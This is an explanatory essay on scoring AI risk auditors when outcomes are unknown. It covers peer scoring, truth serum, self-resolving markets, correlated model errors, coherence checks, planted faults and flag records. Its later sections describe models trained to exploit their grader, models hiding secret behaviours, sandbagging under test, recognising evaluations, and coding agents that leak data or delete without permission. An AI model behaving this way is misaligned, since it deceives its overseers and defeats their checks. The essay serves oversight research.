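The result is encouraging, but the conditions favored the method. Every question resolved that month, and the panel's members were competing to predict the outcome. The participants were also trying to match the forecasts of people who had proved more skilled than they were. Lehmann points out that this is closer to scoring against a trusted proxy for the truth than to having two similar groups predict each other, and wonders whether skilled forecasters would be better at colluding. An audit panel judging a risk that will never resolve lacks the incentive for honesty that a real outcome provides.

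The second study did use two matched groups. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved (a rank correlation of 0.83). Only the baseline, total deaths that year, can be checked. The forecasters' median was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. The error of 99,000 was more than twice the largest effect they estimated for any policy. The actual figure was near their 75th percentile, which is not a bad result for a single forecast, but the similarity of the teams' answers did not reveal that their forecasts were too low.

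In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes departed from them, by 15% on average.

Organisers of the XPT, a tournament about existential risks, later asked forecasters to predict one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among domain experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. We would expect this result if most forecasters gave low estimates, whether or not those estimates were right, because anyone whose own view is typical can predict the others well just by assuming that they agree with her. The result therefore does not establish that the people who understood everyone's arguments favoured the low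 numbers.

### Proxy and surrogate scoring

Proxy scoring grades each auditor against a combination of other reports. If that combination is their mean $r$, for example, an auditor who reports $q$ receives a penalty of $(q-r)^2$. She minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the value of $r$ she expects. This is her true belief only if she thinks the mean is an unbiased estimate of the truth given everything she knows, so private evidence is a problem here too. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring and the Brier score improved forecasts of improbable events by about the same amount, compared with no incentive. This is relevant to auditors because the worst risks they flag are usually improbable.

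Surrogate scoring applies when the grader has a verdict on the outcome that may be wrong. Let $e_1$ be the chance that the verdict misses a real harm, and $e_0$ the chance that it reports a harm that didn't happen. If $S(q,y)$ is an ordinary proper score, the grader uses

$$\tilde S(q,1)=\frac{(1-e_0)S(q,1)-e_1S(q,0)}{1-e_0-e_1},\qquad \tilde S(q,0)=\frac{(1-e_1)S(q,0)-e_0S(q,1)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

after a verdict of "harm" or "no harm" respectively. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of harms and wrongly reports a harm in 2% of harmless cases. A flag at 20% then gets a Brier penalty of 0.794 after a verdict of "harm" and 0.025 after "no harm", instead of 0.64 and 0.04. If the harm really happened, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.794 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.64, exactly as if the grader had known the truth.

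This correction for unreliable incident reports requires that $e_0+e_1$ is below 1, that the auditor's report doesn't affect the reviewer's errors, and that the grader knows the error rates. If the only verdicts come from other auditors, the grader can try to estimate their error rates from how often they agree. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that such estimates typically assume independent errors, an assumption that fails when models make the same mistakes.

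### Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks each respondent for her answer and for her prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. If $\bar x_k$ is the share who gave answer $k$, $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares, and $y_j$ is her own prediction for answer $j$, a standard version gives her

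$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

The sum is highest, at zero, when her predictions are exactly right.

Suppose a grader asks 100 auditors whether a system is too dangerous to launch. All of them predict that 20% will say yes, and 30% do. Those who said yes get $\ln(0.30/0.20)=0.41$ for their answer, those who said no get $\ln(0.70/0.80)=-0.13$, and everyone loses 0.03 for the wrong prediction. This scoring rewards honesty because an auditor who has seen something worrying treats it as evidence that others have seen it too. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts.

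The argument requires a large panel whose members start from the same beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Lehmann notes that respondents in published datasets often start from very different beliefs. The method also works only with categorical answers, though a grader could use the ledger's bands of 5%, 20% and 60% as the categories.

Most experiments on it have told people that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring, and this works surprisingly well. In a study that Lehmann describes, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but only 47% after hearing that a scoring system rewarded truthful answers. People who actually had to donate gave 44%. This is good evidence that the announcement makes answers more truthful, but it hardly tests the scoring formula. Lehmann objects that the announcement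 may also be false, since honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest and the formula's assumptions hold.

Peer scores can make people less honest. In a 2014 experiment, Gao and colleagues had people play a repeated game of peer prediction, a related method. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while players who got a flat fee reported more truthfully. Training AI auditors on peer scores would be a similar game with many more rounds.

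### Markets that resolve themselves

In a self-resolving market, a later and better-informed report grades the earlier ones. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have auditors report one at a time, each seeing all the previous probabilities. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the previous report was $q_0$, an auditor changed it to $q$, and the final report was $r$, she earns

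$$r\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}.$$

An auditor who raises the estimate from 10% to 20% earns 0.125 if the final report is 30%, and loses 0.037 if it is 10%.

She might try to mislead whoever reports last. To prevent this, the last few auditors get a flat fee, so every score depends on a report from someone who has seen several more pieces of evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous report and everyone earns nothing, so lazy agreement pays less than it does under reciprocal scoring.

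The proof assumes that the auditors share the same starting beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. Ten auditors who read the same company report don't meet the independence condition, because they all have the same evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues call empirical tests the most important next step.

### Three models with one blind spot

Suppose three AI auditors put 10% on each risk in a class where 30% come true, because none of them recognises a certain kind of failure. A fourth auditor recognises it and says 30%. The grader compares each report with the median of the other three:

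| Auditor | Report | Peer penalty | Expected Brier score on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three models | 10% | 0 | 0.25 |
| The dissenter | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The three models score perfectly, and the accurate dissenter gets a penalty of 0.04. Scored against real outcomes, she would have beaten them by the same amount. Collecting more flags only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

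A self-resolving market does no better if the models keep their opinion. Suppose the dissenting auditor raises the estimate from 10% to 30%, the next model lowers it back to 10%, and the market closes there. She loses 0.116, and that model gains the same amount unless it traded late enough to receive the flat fee. She can gain only if the later auditors understand what she saw, so the grader should at least circulate her evidence along with her estimate.

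### How often AI models make the same mistakes

The three models in this example are plausible. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared how 16 models judged the severity of failures planted in coding sessions. The correlation between errors reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. These correlations are hard to interpret because other AI models produced the reference ratings. A mistake in the reference makes the judges appear to err together, while a mistake they share with the reference isn't counted as an error.

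Companies often try to solve this by using models from different developers. That helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

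independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have done that less than once. Some of those "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, since people disagree about such sentences too, but Kohli found about two effective votes on a different kind of task as well.

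A majority can also outvote the model that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both got a question wrong on a set of standard benchmarks gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That rate was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company.

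Gorbett and colleagues explain why a different family may do so little. If two auditors wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, they both accept a false claim at a rate of

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose each of two auditors passes 20% of faulty systems as safe. If their errors were independent, 4% of faulty systems would get past both. That share rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% if the correlation is 0.26. Replacing one auditor with a better one that passes only 15% would reduce the share about as much as lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26.

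These two correlations are Gorbett and colleagues' averages, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. Both come from one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With that method, the measured rate of shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another method it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. But Apollo Research found that its best combinations of models always mixed developers, so variety is still worth having when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

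Studies of forecasting report even higher correlations, but these alone don't show a shared blind spot. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, but good forecasters with the same information should agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked at errors instead and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for three developers' older models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But if an error is the distance from a yes-or-no outcome, two auditors who both correctly say 30% have identical errors every time. To find a shared blind spot, the grader has to look for groups of flags where both auditors' probabilities are above the frequency of harm or both are below it, and that requires outcomes.

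Peer scores may also undervalue the most useful member of a panel. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five models' forecasts on 113 questions. Excluding Grok 4 hurt the best combination more than excluding any other model, although Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own. Its forecasts were valuable because they differed from those of the other leading models. A grader who scored each model by its distance from the panel's median would tend to mark Grok 4 down for those differences.

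If a company uses peer scores for AI auditors, it should choose a reference group that has been accurate on real outcomes and includes people who don't get their opinions from the same models. When an auditor receives a large penalty for disagreeing with the group, someone should read her evidence before the penalty affects her pay.

### Coherence checks

A grader can also test a single auditor, without outcomes or other auditors' estimates, by checking whether her probabilities contradict each other. Suppose she gives a 20% chance of an overdose within a year, a 12% chance that the first overdose comes in the first six months, and a 4% chance that it comes in the second six. The last two should add up to 20%, but they add up to 16%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

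Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, or free of contradictions, exactly when no set of bets against it guarantees a profit. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Here, a bettor could buy one-dollar bets on the two half-years from the auditor for 12 and 4 cents, sell her a one-dollar bet on the whole year for 20 cents, and keep 4 cents whatever happened. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stakes, which is about 1.3 cents for these three bets.

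In one experiment, 15 models answered questions about the next day's returns on various stocks, each in a separate session. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to about 20 cents for the least. Irrelevant details in the question could make incoherence ten times worse. An auditor is unreliable if irrelevant wording in a request changes its estimate of a risk, and this test can detect that with little effort.

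*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten such checks. One tests whether the probability of two events both happening equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If an auditor gives a 50% chance that attackers find a leak and a 40% chance that they steal data if they find it, she should give a 20% chance that both happen. Across the models tested, failures on some checks correlated above 0.9 with the Brier score on real outcomes, while failures on others were of little use for predicting it. Andrews and Sarkar also found that the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

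Coherence checks are therefore useful for spotting problems, but not as a training target. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until they passed certain checks. It improved on those checks, but not on others, and its forecasts didn't become more accurate.

The overdose example suggests why. The smallest adjustment that makes the three numbers consistent raises each half-year by 1.3 points and lowers the full year by the same amount. This improves the total of the three Brier scores by about 0.0005, whatever happens. The three models' blind spot worsened the Brier score by 0.04 on every flag, and no coherence check would have found it, because an auditor can halve every probability of harm, move the difference to "nothing happens", and remain coherent.

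Gorbett and colleagues apply a similar check to pairs of models. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and the grader can count such cases without knowing any answers. But if both accept only the false claim, the grader can't distinguish them from two models that are right. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared false acceptances in their written answers, depending on the dataset. It would reveal almost none for a model that has learned to answer such pairs consistently, however often that model was wrong.

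## Testing auditors on checked samples and planted faults

A grader who knows the right answers can score auditors without relying on whether they agree with one another. Experts can usually tell within days whether a flagged flaw is real, without waiting for it to cause harm. They can check a sample of an auditor's flags to estimate how many are right. Planting faults in the material before the audit also makes it possible to estimate how many the auditor misses.

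The largest published example of the first method comes from software security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model searches for vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and developers. Many copies of it examine the same program, each concentrating on a different file. A copy reads the code, picks out a possible flaw and runs the program to test for it. It then either stops without a finding or writes a report with an example attack. Each report is in effect a flag about a flaw, but it has a severity rating instead of a probability.

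Outside security firms reproduce some of these candidates, decide whether they are real, and rate their severity. The software's maintainers receive a report and may write a fix (a patch). A copy of the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracked this work in May and the later version by Anthropic (2026) give these counts:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
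| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Found valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Possible share of all candidates that are valid | 7.5% to 99.2% | 15.8% to 99.0% |

The November column includes findings by other Claude models. In both columns, most of the reports sent to maintainers had no outside review, so the patched findings aren't a subset of those the firms found valid.

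### How the firms' sample was chosen

The last row of the table uses the same worst-case bounds as the ledger of 1,000 flags, counting all 21,119 candidates unreviewed in May first as false alarms and then as real. By November the firms had reviewed more than three times as many candidates as in May, but the list had also grown, and the range was still very wide.

The 90.8% would be a good estimate for the whole list if the firms had reviewed a random sample. They hadn't. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to the human reviewers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) shows how strong this selection was by May. The model had rated 6,202 candidates high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them, or 28%. That leaves only about 148 reviews for the 16,817 candidates it had rated medium or low, which is less than 1%. (The figure is approximate because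 Anthropic's own staff did a few of the assessments.)

About 139 of those 148 were valid, so the lower-rated candidates that reviewers saw were no worse than the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody has said how the 148 were chosen. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a warning from the security company Echo that the 90.8% may describe only the best candidates. The true share is probably still well above the bottom of the range. Even if the odds of being valid were ten times lower for unreviewed candidates than for reviewed ones, about half of the May list would be valid.

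A small random sample would estimate the share of valid candidates on the whole list much better than thousands of selected reviews. If the firms had used 400 of their 6,376 reviews on candidates drawn at random from the list, and 90% of those were valid, the estimate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The firms could still have used the other 5,976 reviews on the candidates that looked most dangerous.

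A program can check some reported flaws, so there is no need to sample them. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects when a running program misuses memory. All 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model found in the Firefox browser proved to be real, which Carlini and colleagues credit to such tools. But AddressSanitizer can't determine whether an attacker could exploit a bug, and many kinds of flaw don't cause a crash.

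### Verdicts that change

Part of the rise from 90.8% to 94.2% must come from something other than improvement in the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August figures as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 valid. Between August and November, the number reviewed rose by 1,368 and the number valid by 1,433. Each new review can add at most one valid finding, so at least 65 earlier rejections must have been changed to confirmations or dropped from the count. A grader who keeps only the latest totals can't tell whether the rate rose because the auditor improved or because earlier results were revised.

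Duplicates also complicate grading, because an auditor who reports one real flaw five times has passed only one test. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts more than 1,600 entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses that label for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, although VulnCheck takes it as a sign that other people found the bugs first.

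The small number of fixes, which VulnCheck also points to, is weak evidence about whether the flags were right, because a patch needs a maintainer with time to write it, and Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down.

### A bug or a vulnerability?

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. No outside firm had reviewed them. The maintainers checked every one, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the verdicts:

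| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability, of low severity | 5 |
| A bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The maintainers checked all 45 findings, so every outcome is known. About 91% were real defects, and 11% were vulnerabilities. The first figure is close to what the security firms found in May under a similarly generous definition. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if it lies outside what the software is meant to defend against. The curl project had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, and the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, so the 11% can't be carried over to findings that the model rates as critical. An auditor who gave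 each of the 45 flags a 90% probability would have been well calibrated if the claim was "this is a real defect" but badly overconfident if it was "this is a vulnerability", and nobody had agreed in advance which definition to use.

### Comparing the severity figures

Severity ratings are harder still, because there are several published figures for how well Claude's ratings hold up:

| When | Findings counted | What counts as a success | Result |
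|---|---|---|---|
| April | 198 reviewed reports | Reviewer chooses the same one of four levels | 89% |
| May | 1,752 findings rated high or critical | Finding is real, and reviewer rates it high or critical | 62.4% |
| May | The 1,587 of those that were real | Reviewer rates it high or critical | 69% |
| November | 1,868 reviewed findings on the public ledger | Reviewer chooses the same one of four levels | 88% |
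| November | The 1,430 of those rated high or critical | Reviewer rates it high or critical | 96% |

April's 89% and May's 62.4% aren't directly comparable. The May figure counts false alarms as severity errors, and excluding them raises it to 69%. But the May test is otherwise more lenient, because a "critical" bug that the reviewer calls "high" passes in May and fails in April. The adjusted May score is still 20 points lower, which suggests that the samples differed. Reviewers took the most severe bugs first, so the 198 early reports may have contained more clear cases.

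The November table, in which the ratings seem to have recovered, covers only reviewed findings on the ledger of bugs Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of the 1,430 that the model rated high or critical, reviewers had moved just 57 to medium or low, leaving 96% at high or critical. Yet by May they had confirmed 493 such findings as real without confirming the high or critical rating. Unless they later reversed hundreds of those decisions, most of the downgraded findings are missing from the November table. Anthropic gives priority to reporting bugs that are still high or critical after review, which would explain their absence. In that case, the sample depends on the reviewers' verdict, and the 96% is very weak evidence of how often the model overrates severity.

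Even in that favourable sample, reviewers agreed with only 170 of the model's 302 "critical" ratings, and called most of the others "high". Help Net Security reports lower agreement for 27 bugs listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, where maintainers and independent scorers upheld one of eight critical ratings. One flaw that let an attacker control other users' workflows dropped from critical to low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A maintainer would know about that requirement at once, but it is hard to see from source code.

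### Faults that the auditor never flagged

Checking an auditor's flags can't reveal the flaws it missed. To find those, the grader needs material in which someone else already knows where the flaws are.

Sometimes experts have already checked a sample of the material being audited. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI models look for mistakes in the tests researchers use to evaluate AI agents. Experts had independently re-reviewed 50 of the tasks and corrected 17, and Tu and colleagues divided these corrections into 24 separate issues. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 (83.3%). With so few issues, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 63% to 95%. The models also flagged problems that weren't on the experts' list, and some of these may be real, so the list can't be used to count false alarms.

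The tool in that study gives each finding a confidence score, described as the model's own probability that the defect is real. It labels findings that score 0.8 or more "confirmed" and suppresses those below 0.3. Tu and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, but a grader could still evaluate them.

An AI auditor may have read about old faults in training, a problem that newly planted faults avoid. Carlini and colleagues moved away from tests based on known vulnerabilities partly because they couldn't tell whether a model had found a flaw or remembered it.

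Airports have tested screeners with planted faults for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software records a hit and reveals that the threat was fictional. Otherwise, it records a miss. Screeners see these images during ordinary work and don't know which bags are tests, so the airport gets daily data on how well they detect a threat that almost never occurs.

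A high hit rate on projected images would not guarantee that screeners stop real weapons. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The investigators had some of those items on their bodies, where projected images never appear. Planted faults likewise measure how well an auditor finds the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, which may not include every kind that matters.

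### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into an AI model and another team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit errors in the system that graded it. Three of the four teams discovered this. The fourth could only talk to the model, whereas the successful teams could also study its internal workings and training data. The result is useful evidence about access, but three successes in four attempts are compatible with detection rates from 19% to 99%.

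AI auditors later played the same game. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that a single investigating agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many separate investigations raised the rate to 42%. Running an agent a hundred times on one flawed model gives a precise estimate of how often it finds that flaw, but the grader wants to know how often it finds flaws in general.

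AuditBench, a set of 56 models released in 2026, is broader. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and doesn't admit to it when asked. Auditing agents did much better on some models than on others, partly because of how the developers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from example conversations, so a detection rate for planted faults depends partly on the method used to plant them.

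These games mostly test whether the auditor can find the flaw. A game run by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025 also included models without a planted flaw, which a test of calibration needs. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed when tested, and another team couldn't reliably tell which. The best method was to train each model briefly on the task and see whether its scores jumped, but this sometimes raised the scores of the unflawed models too. If the auditors had given a probability for each model, the grader could have computed a Brier score from all five, although measuring calibration well would take many more models.

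### Planted failures in coding sessions

Apollo Research used planted faults on a larger scale in its July 2026 study of how well models judge coding sessions. An AI editor inserted a failure into recordings of real sessions in which an AI agent had written software. In the edited version, the agent might leak a password or personal data, ignore an instruction, delete something without permission, or create a security hole. A filter removed sessions that no longer looked plausible, for example because they showed a result from a tool the agent had never called, which left 2,904 sessions. Sixteen models then rated the severity of each from 1 to 10. They were told which type of failure to look for but not what the editor had inserted or where.

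The reference ratings came from several other rounds of review by AI models that knew about the inserted failure. Apollo compared the judges with this reference using rank correlation, which measures how well a judge orders the sessions, and mean absolute error, which measures how many points its ratings are off on average. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation, 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had a mean absolute error of 0.90 points. Averaging the two models' ratings gave a rank correlation of 0.91 and an error of 0.85 points. Averaging repeated ratings from the same model helped much less, because it reduces the model's random variation but not its bias.

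Two of the sessions show what these averages conceal:

| What the agent did | Reference | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the full production system when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | 8 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Saved a website token that is public by design | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

GPT-5.5 rated both sessions 7. A company that reviews every session rated 7 or higher would get one useful alert and one pointless alert from GPT-5.5, and none from the Claude models.

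Apollo's main caveat is that a judge scores well by agreeing with the AI-made reference labels, whether or not those labels are right. Apollo adjusted the reference process until it matched the researchers' view in 99 of the 100 sessions they read. This is good evidence that the labels are sensible, although the researchers had tuned the process to their own judgment. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other (0.93) more than any judge agreed with the reference. The reference set also has only 45 sessions at the top severity of 10, because it is difficult to insert a catastrophe into a routine coding session without making the session implausible.

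In Apollo's study, "calibration" means using the severity scale in the same way as the reference. A rating of 7 means that the failure is fairly serious, not that something has a 70% chance of happening. Absolute error also rewards an unsure judge for giving a rating that leaves out its uncertainty, as it does with probabilities. Suppose a judge puts a 60% chance on a deletion being harmless enough to deserve a 3, and a 40% chance on it having wiped the only backup and deserving a 9. Reporting 3 minimizes its expected error but hides the 40% chance of disaster. A grader who wants calibration should ask for a separate probability, such as the chance that the reference rating is 7 or higher, and score it with a proper scoring rule.

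### Adjusting for the base rate

Planted faults are usually much more common in a test than real faults are in practice, which affects how an auditor's probabilities should be interpreted. Suppose a grader gives an auditor 1,000 systems, half of them faulty. The auditor assigns an 80% probability of a fault to 200 of the faulty systems and 50 of the sound ones. Of these 250 systems, 200 are faulty, so the auditor's 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

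Now she examines 1,000 real systems, of which 2% are faulty, and reacts to the evidence exactly as before. She still assigns an 80% probability of a fault to two fifths of the faulty systems (8 of 20) and a tenth of the sound ones (98 of 980). Only 8 of these 106 systems, or about 7.5%, are faulty.

In general, if $p$ is a probability that was calibrated when a share $b$ of cases were faulty, the matching probability $p'$ for a share $b'$ satisfies

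$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

For the auditor, the odds of 4 to 1 shrink by a factor of 49. Here is what other reports from the same test would mean:

| Probability in a test where half are faulty | Where 10% are faulty | Where 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 31% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 68% | 28% |
| 99% | 92% | 67% |

The adjustment depends heavily on an estimate of the real share of faulty systems. If that share is somewhere between 1% and 5%, the adjusted value of the 80% could be anywhere from 4% to 17%. Experts can estimate the share by examining a random sample of real systems, including ones that no auditor flagged.

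The formula also assumes that the auditor reacts to a given system in the same way in both settings, but she may not. If she knows that real faults are rare, she may already have lowered her probabilities, and adjusting them again would make them far too low. She may also look less carefully when faults are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when one in a hundred did. A grader can check for both effects by running the test at two base rates and telling the auditor each time roughly how common the faults are.

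### Unrealistic faults and recognised tests

An auditor can catch a planted fault by noticing signs that the session was edited, without recognizing the fault itself. If an inserted password sits in a file whose style differs from everything around it, a model may flag the odd style, and its detection rate will then drop sharply on real leaks. A filter like Apollo's removes the worst cases. Testers can also use the tool that planted the faults to make harmless edits to other sessions. If the auditor raises its probability after those edits too, it is reacting to the editing.

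The harmless edits also provide the sound cases needed to measure a false-alarm rate. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, written with David Lie, argues that the agreement on 198 severity ratings did not show how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. It mentions research in which similar models found nearly every real bug but also reported plausible-sounding ones in code that developers had already repaired. Repaired code is a good test because it looks almost identical to the faulty version. An expert should still check any flag on supposedly sound material, since the auditor may have found a real, previously unknown flaw.

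The auditor may also realise it is being tested and try harder. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models could often tell test conversations from real ones. Given a random test conversation and a random real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well be better at it. A grader can reduce the problem by mixing a few planted faults into ordinary work, as airports do, and revealing them only after the auditor has reported. The faults should go in a copy of the system so that nobody launches one by mistake.

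The grader can also run the same session twice with an AI auditor, once with the planted fault and once without. Unlike a human, the AI auditor can start each run with no memory of the other, so the difference between its two probabilities shows how much it reacted to the fault itself.

Finally, the grader can compare the results on planted faults with a random sample of the auditor's real flags that experts have checked. Suppose the planted-fault test, after the base-rate adjustment, implies that 30% of the auditor's real flags in some band are correct, but the experts find that only 10% are. Then the planted faults were too easy, or the auditor recognized them as planted, and the grader should use the experts' figure.

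## What to record for each flag and how to review the record

A grader can compare an auditor's results on planted faults with her real flags only if someone kept her original probabilities. Other methods need facts that are even harder to recover later. For instance, weighting the known outcomes requires the reason for each override, and a manager who tries to remember it two years later may be biased by knowing the outcome.

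The flag record, which is the stored entry for one flag, should therefore capture these facts as they arise:

| Field | What to enter | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and criteria | What counts as "happened", "did not happen" and "ambiguous", who decides, and from which sources | A resolution that the auditor can't adjust |
| Two probabilities | The chance of harm if the system stays unchanged, and if the company makes a stated fix | One forecast to check, whichever way the company decides |
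| Deadline | A final date, with probabilities for one or two earlier dates | Scores for flags that are still open or whose systems retire early |
| Severity | A level on a fixed scale, chosen by someone other than the auditor | Separate results for grave harms |
| Evidence | The files, tests and interviews behind the flag, and how the auditor selected them | Fair peer scores, and expert estimates of prevented harms |
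| Auditor | A name or, for an AI auditor, the model version, prompt, tools and settings | Separate track records, and repeat runs |
| Decision | The date, the choice, who made it, the reason, and any safeguards already in place | Weights for the known outcomes, and narrower ranges for the hidden ones |
| Outcome checks | The date, method and result of each check, including those that found nothing | An estimate of how much a silence is worth |
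| Reason for closing | One code from a short list | Sorting flags into resolved, censored and hidden |

The auditor completes her fields before the company decides, and nobody should be able to edit them afterwards. The company enters the decision, and someone independent of both enters the outcome checks. *Beyond Self-Resolution* shows the danger of combining these jobs through the example of a company that wants to hire a contractor to move its software to a new system. The company could ask a language model, in a single request, to read the bids, pick a winner, judge whether the work succeeded and set the payment. The paper instead proposes turning each bid into a fixed record of claims and sources, keeping the hiring decision in a second record, and paying the winner according to outside evidence such as hidden tests.

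Severity needs its own field because a combined "risk score" can't be split back into probability and severity. A score of 20 could mean a 20% chance of a harm worth 1 point or a 2% chance of a harm worth 10, and only the percentages can be compared with outcomes.

The evidence field can follow the practice of financial auditors. *AS 1215*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees auditors of American public companies, requires enough detail for an experienced auditor unconnected to the job to understand what the team did, when, and what it found. The file must include evidence that contradicts the auditor's conclusion, and a team member who disagrees with the conclusion should record the disagreement. The file must also identify the items the auditor inspected. In one example, the auditor notes that she started with invoice 452 and took every 40th invoice after it. An AI auditor's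 record should likewise describe how its test questions were chosen, since 500 questions drawn at random from customers' conversations are very different evidence from 500 written to make the system fail.

Changing an AI auditor's model version or prompt in effect creates a new auditor, whose track record may be better or worse. Keeping the exact inputs lets a grader run a newer model on old flags, which is impossible with people. But the newer model's training data may include the outcomes, so its results on old public incidents could look far too good.

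### Risks that the auditor examined and passed

An AI auditor needs to record a short entry for each risk it examined and decided not to flag, because flags alone can't show what it missed. In financial auditing, researchers can count the companies that failed without a going-concern warning because every audited company gets a report, with or without a warning.

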